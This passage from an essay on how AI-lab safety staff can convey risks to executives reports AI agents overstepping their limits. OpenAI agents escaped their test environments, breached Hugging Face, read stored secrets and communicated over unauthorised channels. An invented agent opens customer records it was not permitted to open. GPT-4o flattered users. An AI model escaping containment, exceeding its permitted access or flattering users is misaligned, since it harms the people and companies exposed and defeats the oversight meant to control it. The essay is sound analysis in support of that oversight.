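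This suggests expressing the unfamiliar risk in the permissions problem in a familiar unit, such as "unauthorised actions per day", which resembles the outage and support figures that executives already track. It also suggests that while a regulator is investigating the company, the researcher might do better to present the finding as a breach of an existing security policy than as the first sign of a new kind of AI behaviour. Both suggestions extrapolate from Luo and colleagues' study, which looked at ordinary business proposals and didn't measure the size of any safety risk.

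When Luo and colleagues added novelty to their analysis, the coefficient for benefits fell from 0.24 to −0.11 and lost statistical significance. The downward curve for legitimacy also lost significance, but the curve for novelty remained significant. Their final model has 26 predictors for only 81 pairs, so it could easily pick up chance patterns. The result on novelty therefore deserves more confidence than the advice about matching issues to threats, and both concern attention as the seller perceived it. *Attention Focus and New Opportunities* argues that competing issues weaken the link between attention to an industry change and action on it.

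### How thresholds sort issues in and out

If people's feelings respond poorly to the size of a problem, a company can decide in advance what size requires a response. Slovic proposes something similar for genocide, with legal and institutional mechanisms to enforce a response when emotions don't prompt one. The equivalent at an AI developer is a severity threshold, a rule that sends an issue to senior managers once it reaches a set level of severity.

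Whether an issue reaches an executive depends a great deal on the wording of the rule. Suppose the company in the invented case holds a release if unauthorised actions exceed 0.01% of runs. The researcher's measured rate of 0.0075% is below that limit, so the issue never reaches the executive. But the 95% interval for that rate is about 0.0015% to 0.022%, so the test doesn't show whether the agent's true rate is above or below the limit. If the true rate is 0.0075%, the researcher would need roughly 600,000 runs to show with the same confidence that it is below 0.01%.

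A limit of 100 events a day would catch the same result, and would allow fewer events per run as usage grew. A rule that any access to customer records blocks the release would ignore frequency, so one such event in 40,000 runs would be enough, even if the researcher and the executive agreed that it was a fluke. None of these rules is obviously right, but a researcher who knows which one applies can report the quantity it uses, or argue openly that it measures the wrong thing.

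A case that falls just outside a company's threshold can go unreported, as happened with a ChatGPT account in 2025. The case involved a dangerous user, not a model flaw like the one in the permissions case, but staff again had to show that a concern met a company's criteria. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems flagged the account, and the company banned it after human review without telling the police. In February 2026, the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, confirmed the earlier decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister, writing that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a referral.

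About a dozen employees discussed the conversations, and some urged senior managers to contact the police, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. Accounts differ on how the company reached its decision. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that plaintiffs accuse OpenAI's global affairs team of overruling the safety team's recommendation. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denied that public relations played any part and said the head of global affairs was not involved. In November 2026, OpenAI asked a court to dismiss 41 of the lawsuits (Infobae, *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo*, 2026). A judge has also ordered the release of the ChatGPT logs, due on 8 December (Global News, *OpenAI loses bid to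 keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret*).

The Independent's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago* reports that OpenAI's threshold required a risk of serious physical harm that was both imminent and credible. Requiring both excludes a case in which the possible harm is extreme but nobody can say when it might happen. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user may pose an imminent risk without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. She added that the company would refer the same account to the police under the new criteria. Whether the same conversations led to a referral therefore depended on the rule, however well anyone argued the case. The Next Web (2026) points out that the change is voluntary and that OpenAI can reverse it at any time.

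A lower threshold would send police more reports about people who would never have hurt anyone and expose more private conversations, so lowering it isn't clearly the right response. For someone inside a company, it is probably more useful to separate the argument that a case meets the threshold from the argument that the threshold is wrong, since the two need different evidence. It isn't publicly known which argument the employees made.

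### Estimates of extinction risk

Some staff at AI developers also estimate the chance that AI will cause human extinction. Suppose one of them tells an executive that it is 10% (an invented figure). That is over a thousand times the 0.0075% in the permissions memo, and the harm would be far worse. But the executive may have no idea how to act on it, whereas they can respond to the memo by assigning an engineer.

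A decision depends on how the risk differs between options. If the chance is 10% whatever this company does, the estimate doesn't favour any choice the executive could make. If a three-month delay would reduce it to 9.9%, the case for delay rests on the difference of 0.1 percentage points. With eight billion people alive, that difference amounts to eight million deaths in expectation, far more than most people would intuitively expect from so small a percentage. But nobody has a track record of estimating such differences, and an executive can reasonably ask where the 0.1 came from. The organisational psychologist Karl Weick argued that describing a problem on a massive scale can make people less able to act on it.

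Employees who raise the worry can also propose a decision, as did the staff in Mills's account who wanted to stop training new models. An estimate of extinction risk is much more directly relevant to a decision that large than to whether to add two days of monitoring.

A researcher still has good reason to state her estimate when no decision is pending. An executive who hears only her request for two days of monitoring may think she considers the matter minor. If she privately believes there is a 10% chance of extinction, omitting that misleads the executive about why she is asking.

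The estimate also affects how the executive should read later evidence. Suppose a test result is three times as likely if a model is dangerous as if it is safe. By Bayes' rule, someone who first put the chance of danger at 1% should move to about 3%, while someone who started at 10% should move to 25%. Two people could therefore agree about the test but disagree about whether to delay, without realising that the disagreement came from their starting estimates. Stating those estimates would at least show them where they differ.

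However, repeating the number is unlikely to help much. If the result on novelty from Luo and colleagues applies here, a familiar claim will draw little attention. The estimate is more useful if the researcher explains its basis, what would change it, and which upcoming decision it affects most.

### Risks that nobody can count

A serious objection to this arithmetic is that it favours risks that are easy to measure. The permissions problem has a log, a rate and an interval, but the possibility that a model conceals its intentions from testers may have none of these. Managers who expect a number will tend to fund the risk that comes with one. A number can also make an estimate seem more precise than it is. Readers of the memo may remember only "about 150 a day", even though the interval goes up to 438 and the estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten if the tests are unrealistic.

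The objection is right about the first danger, and careful reporting only partly removes it. The second danger is easier to deal with. The researcher can write "probably between 30 and 440 a day, if customers use the agent roughly as our tests do", which is longer but hard to mistake for a measurement. Avoiding numbers would not solve either problem. "Very rare" is also an estimate, just without a stated figure, and OpenAI's threshold for referrals excluded the Tumbler Ridge account without using a number.

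When the researcher can't measure how often a risk occurs, she can still describe its severity and who would be exposed, and say that the frequency is unknown. She shouldn't invent a rate to make the entry match the others. It also helps to distinguish "we looked and found nothing" from "we have no way of looking", because the rule of three gives an upper limit only in the first case. She can also give the executive something to approve without stating a probability, for example "We can't currently test whether the agent hides its actions, and two engineers could build a test in a month."

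## Making a risk concrete

An executive can accept the estimate of 150 unauthorised actions a day without knowing what one looks like. The researcher with the permissions log could make the risk concrete with a measurement, a demonstration, an incident or one person's story, and the executive would learn something different from each.

| | In the permissions case | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
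|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Three unauthorised actions in 40,000 test runs | Roughly how often the problem occurs in tests | What one of these actions does to a customer |
| Demonstration | The executive watches the agent open a folder of invented customer records | That it can happen | How often it happens when nobody sets it up |
| Incident | The agent opens a real customer's records during a trial | That it has happened despite the safeguards in place | Whether it was a fluke |
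| Individual's story | A customer describes what followed when strangers saw her records | What the harm is like | Whether it affects anyone else |

The researcher can produce a measurement or a demonstration before anyone is hurt. An incident or a true story usually comes too late to prevent the first harm, and she can't arrange to have either before the release review.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

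In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and the new version turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), is unusually frank about the launch decision.

At OpenAI, experienced staff try out each new model before launch, in what the company informally calls "vibe checks". Some of these testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while, and some testers were more concerned about the model's tone and style.

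OpenAI's launch process had no evaluation for sycophancy. The evaluations it did have generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. The company then had to decide whether to hold back the update despite these results because of what it calls "the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update and completed the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began withdrawing the update, which took about 24 hours.

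The A/B result was weaker evidence than it looked, because people are likely to rate a model highly if it flatters them, so good ratings couldn't distinguish a sycophantic model from a helpful one. OpenAI also believes ratings helped cause the problem, because training for the update used thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as an additional signal, which can favour agreeable answers.

The testers could probably have made their worry concrete with little work. For example, they could have written twenty messages in which a user proposes something foolish or dangerous, and put the old and new models' replies side by side. Users did something similar after the launch. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy & OpenAI* (2025) collects their examples, in which ChatGPT praised a plan to sell "shit on a stick" and told a user who reported having stopped their medication and hearing radio signals through the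 walls that it was proud of them.

Nobody can know whether a page of such replies would have stopped the launch, but it would have been harder to dismiss as subjective. The post-mortem is also the company's explanation of its own embarrassing decision, and a gap in the tests is easier to admit than haste. Georgetown Law cites a Financial Times report from two weeks before the launch that OpenAI had substantially cut the time and resources it spent on safety testing.

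OpenAI said afterwards that it would add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process and treat behaviour problems, such as deception, hallucination and personality, as reasons to block a launch. It had previously used its hallucination and deception evaluations more to track progress. It also committed to blocking launches based on proxy measurements or qualitative signals even when A/B tests look good, which matters most to a tester who has only a hunch. The company planned an optional "alpha" phase for users willing to give early feedback, more weight for hands-on testing, and release notes that list known limitations. When Georgetown Law published its brief three months later, OpenAI had not arranged independent verification of the fixes.

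### Stories about one person

The replies users posted were persuasive partly because each involved a particular person. Charities have long assumed that one person's story moves people more than a statistic, and psychologists call this the identifiable victim effect.

In the best-known experiment, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic's *Sympathy and callousness* (2007), participants could donate part of a small payment to a charity fighting hunger in Africa. Those who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average, while those who read statistics about millions of hungry people gave $1.14. Those who read both gave $1.43, which weakens the case for the common advice to combine numbers with a story.

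Later research has been much less encouraging. *The identifiable victim effect* (Lee and Feeley, 2016) combined the available experiments and found an average correlation of about 0.05. At that size, which version a person read would explain about a quarter of one percent of the variation in willingness to help. The effect seemed reliable mainly under narrow conditions, such as when a request for money came with a photograph of a single child in poverty who bore little responsibility for the situation.

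Direct attempts to repeat the early experiments have done worse. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the Rokia study, by Maier and colleagues in 2024, and records it as a failure. They found a partial eta squared (a measure, from 0 to 1, of the share of variation a factor explains) of 0.000, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.003. The failure isn't conclusive, because their participants made hypothetical donations, while the original participants gave real money.

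In a sample of 2,003 Americans, another team repeated a 2005 experiment by Kogut and Ritov. The original experiment had suggested that identifying a victim matters particularly when there is only one, with an effect of 0.062 on the same scale, but the repeat found an effect of 0.00.

*The elusive power of the individual victim* (2018) reports two experiments that found no difference between appeals about one victim and appeals about many. Its discussion suggests that less analytical readers may respond more to a single victim, and that people who want their donation to have the greatest impact may respond more to statistics. If so, executives who routinely work from dashboards may respond weakly to a story, though nobody seems to have tested this.

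There is better evidence that stories affect feelings than that they affect behaviour. In *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* (2024), information about a particular victim raised emotion in all three studies that measured it. None of the four studies that measured willingness to donate found an increase, and one found a decrease. The combined analysis of political framing experiments found a similar gap between emotion and behaviour.

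So the researcher shouldn't expect a customer's story to get her a delay just by arousing sympathy. It may still be worth telling for the information it contains. The reply about medication showed people something about GPT-4o that approval ratings hadn't, and they could see why it mattered without feeling anything for the user.

### Near misses

In the permissions log example, the agent opened the records in the customer folder and nothing leaked. This was a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't, partly by luck. An executive might take it as a warning or as a sign that the safeguards work.

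Experiments by the management researchers Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley suggest that people readily adopt the second reading. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), participants read about the manager of an unmanned space mission who had made some questionable decisions, such as skipping a review. In one version, the mission succeeded. In another, it ran into a problem that would have destroyed the spacecraft if not for luck. In a third, the luck was absent and the mission failed. The manager's decisions were the same in all three versions, but participants judged the manager much more harshly after the failure, and rated the lucky manager about as well as the successful one. The participants included NASA staff as well as students.

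Wording can reverse part of this effect. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012), Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin compared near misses that people could see as disasters that did not occur with those they could see as disasters that almost happened. The first kind made people underestimate the danger and take more risk the next time, while the second countered that effect and encouraged precautions. The pattern held for decisions about evacuating a house before a hurricane, booking a cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water.

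These experiments resemble the permissions case more than the charity research does, because they involve professional judgements about risk. But the participants responded to written scenarios, and none of them had a launch date to meet.

The researcher could apply the finding by changing "the agent opened customer records, but nothing leaked" to "the agent opened customer records, and nothing leaked only because this test had no internet connection, which our customers' systems will have." She first has to find out why nothing leaked. If a safeguard stopped the leak and will still be running after the launch, calling the event a near-disaster would mislead the executive. If she doesn't know what stopped it, she can say so, and not knowing is a fairly good reason to investigate before the release.

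### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI had several warnings of this kind in 2026. In late May, one of its teams saw agents reaching the internet without permission and communicating through an unauthorised channel. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted the company to suspicious activity, and the on-call staff decided they didn't need to stop the evaluation, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

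The decision to carry on is consistent with the near-miss experiments, since nothing terrible had happened yet. Poor communication explains it about as well. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant the communication between agents was. OpenAI now says it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

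In July, during internal tests of their hacking ability, OpenAI's models escaped the environments meant to isolate them. They broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where they ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into OpenAI's own systems and could read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI linked it to its own agents on 20 July. METR and Redwood Research, two outside research organisations, investigated the agents' behaviour separately.

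Managers then took costly action:

- OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case what could resume.
- It paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, as OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes.
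- It held back its largest planned run of that kind until 28 August, the date given in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Smaller-scale training and evaluations went on in the meantime, as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes.
- It extended monitoring to all tool-using training and evaluation of its more capable models. OpenAI estimates that this costs roughly 20% of the computing power it monitors.
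- A senior executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work in August, according to a single source in NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026), a Reuters report.

In the ignored emails, employees had complained of too little monitoring during tests. OpenAI found that its current monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face if it had been running.

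The incident very probably changed what managers paid attention to, and OpenAI itself calls it a "warning shot". But comparing their attention after the earlier abstract warning with their attention after the incident can't isolate the effect of framing, because no one presented the same facts in two ways. Managers also had new evidence and new outside pressure, as they did with OpenAI's later pause in September. By late August, that pressure included a subpoena from Alabama's attorney general.

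At almost the same time, on 7 August, OpenAI said that it could not rule out "critical" hacking capabilities in Astra, a model it was preparing for release. It slowed Astra's development because its safety framework required it to, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI gives both the attack and Astra's possible capabilities as reasons for its new safeguards, so some of the slowdown might well have happened without the attack. The first pause is easier to attribute to the attack, because OpenAI imposed it immediately afterwards.

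The Astra decision is also some evidence that a measurement can lead managers to change a schedule before anyone is harmed, if they have agreed in advance which results require a response. But OpenAI made the decision less than three weeks after tracing the attack to its own models, when executives were probably more willing than usual to apply the rule strictly. An unnamed source in Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) says the incident started a broader shift in how AI developers think about scaling up safely.

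### Demonstrations from outside

Researchers can show that an incident is possible before one happens. Two groups of outside security researchers did this with OpenAI in 2026, and the company's first reaction poorly predicted how quickly it acted.

In July, the security company Hacktron told OpenAI that it had found a way into OpenAI's systems with the help of an AI model made by Anthropic. The work took under 72 hours, according to The Hacker News. The team proved its access by proposing a harmless change to OpenAI's code, and then stopped.

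The New York Times reported that Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's security chief, called it "pretty sad" in a shared Slack channel that the researchers had gone to such lengths. One of them, Mohan Pedhapati, said OpenAI seemed angry with them. Even so, according to Hacktron, OpenAI confirmed a fix about 14 hours after the researchers' report. Stuckey later apologised, and the company paid the team $6,500.

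In September, by contrast, OpenAI didn't answer the Objective-See Foundation's report of a flaw that exposed ChatGPT users' private chats until Patrick Wardle contacted people he knew at the company. The flaw also let an attacker invisibly interact with a user's browser sessions. OpenAI paid the group $500, which Wardle considered low for such a severe flaw.

A spokesman for OpenAI told The New York Times that the company acted immediately on flaws that independent researchers raised. The 14-hour response to Hacktron fits that description, but Wardle's account of the first report does not. Both groups had a technically convincing case, but Hacktron had a direct channel to the head of security, while Objective-See's report initially sat in a queue. Two cases can't prove that the channel caused the difference in response, and researchers whose reports go smoothly have little reason to contact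 a journalist.

A plausible reason for the irritation with Hacktron, apart from wounded pride, is that part of the team's work involved the open-source software that runs OpenAI's forum, and testing the forum was outside the company's bug bounty programme. OpenAI said it paid for the flaw on its own side, not for the actions against that software. An employee who demonstrates a problem without permission would probably risk more than an annoyed message. The researcher with the permissions log can avoid most of this risk by first agreeing on the scope with the head of security, using invented customer records, and stopping as soon as the agent opens the folder.

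In November, OpenAI announced that it was more than quadrupling its rewards for critical findings, with up to $172,000 for exceptional ones. Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați* (2026) reproduces the post. It did not mention either group, so any connection is a guess.

### Fixing the example and leaving the cause

A concrete example often has an obvious fix, and managers may consider the problem solved once engineers have made it. OpenAI's response in early July shows how this can happen. After the agents caused an outage, the security team closed a route it knew about, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the affected service. The company then resumed its hacking evaluations. By 8 July the agents had regained internet access, and within days they had gained access to Hugging Face's systems.

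The team was right to make those repairs, but the repairs didn't address the causes that OpenAI later identified. During training, agents had sometimes earned rewards for getting around restrictions. They also rarely gave up on tasks that looked impossible. Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed through their unauthorised channel came from those 198. Rebuilding one service could not change how agents had been rewarded or how rarely they gave up, and the company's monitors still didn't cover the evaluation.

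The more thorough response after the attack wasn't enough either. According to The New York Times, OpenAI disclosed in September that its latest model had broken through new safeguards and reached the internet, and a retrospective review found other cases that had gone undetected. The later cases suggest that blocking known routes one at a time won't keep up with a model that looks for new ones. They don't show that managers fixed only the July example, because they may have had different causes.

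Similarly, withdrawing the GPT-4o update removed one bad version within a day but did not address the cause, the tendency of user ratings to reward flattery. The Stanford researcher Sanmi Koyejo said at the time that a full solution would need substantial changes to how companies develop and train models.

An abstract description of the cause may often get no response, in which case a narrow fix is better than nothing. But the narrow fix can make the next warning less convincing, because the executive remembers having dealt with the problem.

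### Tying an example to its class

To avoid this, the researcher has to say what general problem the example illustrates. Suppose one of the three unauthorised actions in her larger test also involved customer records. If she shows the executive only that run, the natural response is to lock the folder. But suppose she checks the other two runs and finds that in all three, a permitted tool failed and the agent looked for another way to finish its task. That description covers all three runs, and she can use it to predict where the problem will turn up next.

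She could tell the executive, "The agent opened customer records when its normal tool failed. We have seen the same thing twice more, with different folders. Locking the customer folder would have prevented one of the three." The last sentence is the most important because it shows that the obvious repair would not have prevented the other two incidents.

The description might be wrong, since people easily find patterns in a sample as small as three runs. She can test it by making tools fail deliberately in a few thousand new runs. If unauthorised actions become much more common, she has found at least one real cause, and if they don't, she has avoided assigning engineers to the wrong problem.

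After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI similarly built a test that it can repeat on every later model. The test uses the hardest tasks from the same evaluation and checks whether a model attacks the surrounding security infrastructure instead of doing its assigned task. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried this in 56% of tests that simulated the original conditions, while Astra never did.

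A test like this can still be too similar to the original example. A model might behave well on the hardest hacking tasks but misbehave when a customer's database rejects a request. Even zero attempts in 100 tests would be compatible with a true rate of about 3%, by the rule of three.

The researcher can reduce the first problem by varying the tools, folders and kinds of task, and by withholding some variants from the engineers who build the fix. She can then agree with the executive on what will count as fixed. "Engineers have locked the customer folder" is easy to confirm but covers only one case. "No unauthorised actions in 40,000 runs with failing tools, including kinds of task the engineers haven't seen" takes longer to check, but engineers can't meet it just by locking one folder.

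## Choosing which stakes to name: reputation, law, revenue or duty

An executive who understands the permissions problem, and has watched the agent open a folder it shouldn't, still needs a reason to put the problem ahead of the launch. The researcher can offer several true ones: a journalist might find out, a customer might sue, large clients might refuse to give the agent real work, or people who trusted the company with their records might come to harm. The reason she leads with affects both how worried the executive becomes and what fix the executive will accept.

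### Threats and opportunities

Early management research on this question looked at a simpler choice, whether to present an issue as a threat or an opportunity. Jane Dutton and Susan Jackson argued in 1987 that managers sort strategic issues into these two categories, and that the category affects what the organisation does. In their account, a threat is negative, likely to bring a loss and hard to control, and an opportunity is the opposite on each count. The following year they reported that managers were more sensitive to signs of threat than of opportunity. That should help safety researchers get managers' attention, since they usually bring bad news.

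Framing a safety issue as a threat may not help managers respond to it well. Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton proposed in 1981 that threats make organisations rigid. People take in less information, decisions move to the top, and everyone falls back on what they already know how to do. This works well enough if the threat is familiar, but a new threat may need a response that nobody has practised. Prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose under risk, predicts roughly the opposite. People who expect a loss tend to gamble to avoid it, as most did in an experiment that described the options for fighting a disease in terms of deaths.

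Clark Gilbert's 2005 study of newspapers facing digital media seemed to reconcile the two ideas. ESCP's *Overcoming organizational inertia when a paradigm change is necessary* explains that he separated two kinds of inertia: resource rigidity, where a company fails to change what it invests in, and routine rigidity, where it fails to change the processes that use the investment. Gilbert concluded that managers released money if and only if they saw the change as a threat, but that seeing it as a threat also made their routines more rigid. So a newspaper might pay for a website and then run it much like the printed paper. A separate unit could avoid this, because its staff could treat the internet as an opportunity without worrying about funding.

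Similarly, an executive alarmed by the permissions log might double the testing budget, and the testers might then run the same tests twice as often. The agent seems to look in other folders when a tool fails, so if those tests rarely make a tool fail, the extra money would achieve very little.

However, König, Graf-Vlachy and Schöberl (2021) only partly replicated Gilbert's finding in *Opportunity/Threat Perception and Inertia in Response to Discontinuous Change*. They followed companies in book retailing and telecommunications over time and found cases his account couldn't explain. They separated "threat" and "opportunity" into whether managers expect a loss or a gain and how much control they think they have. An imminent loss freed resources only when managers felt moderately in control. An expected gain could also free resources, at least when managers thought the change especially relevant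 and felt strongly in control of it. A loss combined with little sense of control could make routines more rigid.

The evidence on opportunities is mixed. *Organizational Actions in Response to Threats and Opportunities* tested ideas from threat rigidity and prospect theory, and found that threats affected organisations' actions as predicted but opportunities did not.

If the replication is right, "our agent could expose customer records and we don't know how to stop it" is a poor way to ask for help, because it describes a loss that the company seems unable to control. The researcher could add what the company can do, for example "two engineers could test the likely cause before the launch". She shouldn't exaggerate this, because an executive who thinks the problem is nearly solved may see no need to spend anything, and will trust her less after finding out that it wasn't.

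These studies observed whole companies adapting to new technology, often over years, and none compared different wordings of a memo. OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face attack doesn't clearly fit the pattern, since the company moved engineers to security and also changed how it ran and monitored its evaluations.

### The business case and the moral case

Threat and opportunity both describe consequences for the company. A researcher can also appeal to duty. However, in slides from Ethical Systems (2016), the management professor David Mayer cites 2006 work by Scott Sonenshein for the observation that employees tend not to talk about morality when they try to influence management.

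Sonenshein's research, like Andersson and Bateman's 2000 study of environmental issues, showed that people can justify a social issue on instrumental grounds (it serves the company) or on normative ones (it is right). But Alt and Craig (2016), in *Selling Issues with Solutions*, judged the earlier research inconclusive about when either kind of argument makes success more likely. They also criticized earlier studies for mixing up how people argue for an issue with how they design a solution. Many attempts to raise social issues fail because there is no workable solution, and researchers who ignore this could wrongly blame the argument.

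Mayer, Ashford and colleagues (2019), in *The money or the morals?*, compared the two kinds of language directly. According to Michigan Ross, the business school where Mayer and Ashford work, the team ran a series of surveys and an experiment on issues such as protecting the environment, expanding health care and reducing poverty. Retrofit Magazine reports that they asked more than 400 US employees about times they had spoken up. According to Mayer's slides on an early version of the work, the researchers asked employees which arguments they had used and managers how effective the appeal was.

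Moral language was more influential than economic language, and it worked best when it fitted the company's values and mission. The proposed mechanism is anticipated guilt, in which managers commit resources because they expect to feel bad if they do nothing. In the early version, economic language had no effect, and moral language without that fit helped only sometimes. A chart in the slides shows all the effectiveness ratings between 5 and 6, so they differed by less than one point.

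The surveys rely on memory, so the experiment is better evidence that the language made a difference. But a manager can usually support a charity or a recycling scheme without delaying the company's main product, while the researcher may be asking the manager to delay it.

The finding about fit with the company's values is probably the most useful one for the researcher. According to Rice Business's account of the study, Sonenshein advises listening closely to what a company tells itself and others about its values, then echoing it. If the researcher says "It would be wrong to launch this," she is appealing to her own values. She could instead appeal to a promise the executive has probably repeated in public: "We tell customers that they decide what the agent may open, and in these runs they didn't."

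### What technology staff say has worked

People who do this work at technology companies mostly describe making the business case. Wang, Datta and Dickerson (2024), in *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization*, interviewed 16 people from 13 companies between July and September 2023. The companies had from a few dozen to more than 50,000 employees and worked in fields such as health care, finance and entertainment. Ten interviewees were scientists or engineers, four were managers or executives, and two worked on products.

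All of them named fear of bad press as a major motive. Six said it was useful to have a ready list of other companies' public failures, and one said that "the most effective thing was pointing to failures of other companies". Such examples helped show managers that things can go wrong even at a company that thinks it is in control. Good press was a much weaker motive. The only notable exception was an organisation that had won a public ethics award and wanted to live up to it.

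Nearly all the interviewees also mentioned legal compliance, and almost as many said they had to recast their concerns in terms of usefulness. When one team wanted as much data as possible, an interviewee told them that a more transparent product would get people to talk more and so produce more data. Another interviewee, in finance, doubted that any company would care much about fairness until it "starts hurting their wallets".

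Some interviewees presented responsible AI as an opportunity. Seven mentioned that publicity about companies mistreating or dismissing their responsible AI teams gave other firms a chance to set themselves apart. This appealed to companies that couldn't afford to compete on the largest models. But one interviewee pointed out that nobody agrees on how much responsibility is enough, so a company can claim to be responsible without doing much.

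Three interviewees recommended combining numbers with a story about what a user experiences. The story was usually easier to produce, and seven interviewees said they needed better ways to measure the problem. This advice conflicts slightly with the original Rokia experiment, in which statistics reduced what people gave. But the interviewees had a different purpose, since a manager needs the number to compare the problem with other priorities.

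One interviewee said that appealing to people's morals often worked. Others linked their requests to company values. For example, if the chief executive had written to staff about "rigor and quality", they would present the requested work as an instance of both.

Wang and colleagues asked what had worked in the past, so their interviews can't show how often the same tactics failed. Two of the three researchers disclose that they worked at a company that sells in this field. The study is good evidence of which arguments practitioners rely on, but weaker evidence that those arguments are the best available.

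### How fear of publicity can backfire

A company that fears bad publicity can reduce the risk by fixing the problem or by making it harder for outsiders to discover. Wang and colleagues found signs of the second response. One interviewee's company was working on responsible AI but was too afraid to talk about it publicly, or to build anything that would make the work visible, in case a journalist judged it inadequate.

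Lawsuits can have the same effect. One interviewee explained that press coverage makes lawsuits more likely, including weak ones, and that even a weak lawsuit may reach discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents. The company may win the case and still have its internal messages published. The same person described uncertainty about whether doing the work at all might create legal risk. Another saw a reason not to go beyond current law, because future rules might conflict with what the company had built.

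A court might order a company to produce a document like the permissions log. If the researcher writes that "this will be a disaster if it gets out", the legal department may quickly meet with her and advise her to put less in writing. A judge's order to release the ChatGPT logs in the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits makes court-ordered disclosure a more realistic worry than it might have seemed in 2023.

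She could reduce this risk by keeping the memo factual. "The agent opened customer records once in 40,000 runs, and we have not yet confirmed why" is less embarrassing than speculation about headlines. She could also note that a record of finding and fixing a problem may look better than a record of avoiding the question. Whether that holds legally depends on the case, so she should ask a company lawyer before relying on it.

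Publicity also favours problems that make a good news story. Journalists would find it easy to report that a customer's medical records were exposed, but hard to report a slow decline in how carefully engineers review the agent's work, even if the decline did more damage in the end.

### What a business framing leaves out

The best evidence on this comes from *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024), which draws on interviews conducted between February and July 2023 with 26 people who worked on AI ethics at eight technology companies. Half the participants worked at social media companies and half at firms that sell mainly to other businesses.

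These staff had little authority over products, so they recast ethical concerns as one of three things that companies already cared about.

- Regulation. This was the most effective. One participant said that if a single lawyer calls something a legal requirement, it overrides any amount of disagreement from executives. Some companies had created whole teams for documenting models or for reducing unfairness in the delivery of adverts.
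- Product quality. Staff argued that a fairer or more accurate product was simply a better one. Some did this deliberately to avoid arguments about values, while others sincerely saw no difference between the two.
- Crisis response. When a problem became a public embarrassment or was plainly hurting many people, ethics staff gained unusual freedom to change products. The extra power was temporary, but some changes lasted. One engineer's method for handling sensitive content in high-risk periods grew into a broader project.

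Issues that fitted none of these were rarely a priority. One product manager said that if fairness work carried no legal risk in the near or medium term and would clearly hurt the product, "there's just virtually no way to get that work on the road".

Arguments based on law or product quality left some concerns out. Some participants said that legal compliance had taken over much of their teams' work, leaving too little room to explain decisions to users or give them more control. One wanted to promote better local content for civic engagement, but the product team objected that such a "little sliver of content" wouldn't affect its main goals. The argument from product quality usually depends on how many users a problem reaches, so work on problems that affect small groups is hard to justify, however serious those problems are.

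A business framing can also lead managers to choose a poor solution. At one company, leaders wanted to cut civic and political content across the platform to keep users entertained, and another team had to argue that some of it was valuable. A quality framing is also weak because it relies on the company's own measure of quality, and the flattering version of GPT-4o had looked like an improvement by that measure.

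The framing may not have caused all of this. A company that won't fund explainability when staff describe it as a legal matter might also refuse when they describe it as a duty. On that view, the business framing helped a few issues and made no difference to the rest. But Ahlawat and colleagues also found that staff narrowed their requests in advance because they expected product teams to object. Because staff never made the fuller requests, nobody can tell which ones might have succeeded. This seems the most serious drawback of relying on business arguments, and it is easy to overlook because it leaves no record.

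Both interview studies took place in 2023, before the incidents at OpenAI in 2026, and mostly concern unfairness and other harms from ordinary products. More recent accounts of staff at frontier developers, such as Mills's reporting on OpenAI and Anthropic, describe what employees fear but don't compare the arguments they used on executives.

The events of 2026 have probably made more safety problems fit a business framing. In 2023, an executive might have thought it speculative that an agent would escape from its test environment. Since then, an agent has escaped, and OpenAI has faced a subpoena and weeks of bad publicity as a result. A model that conceals its reasoning from testers is still hard to frame as a business problem, unless the concealment leads to an incident that outsiders notice.

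### Moral language at a company with a safety mission

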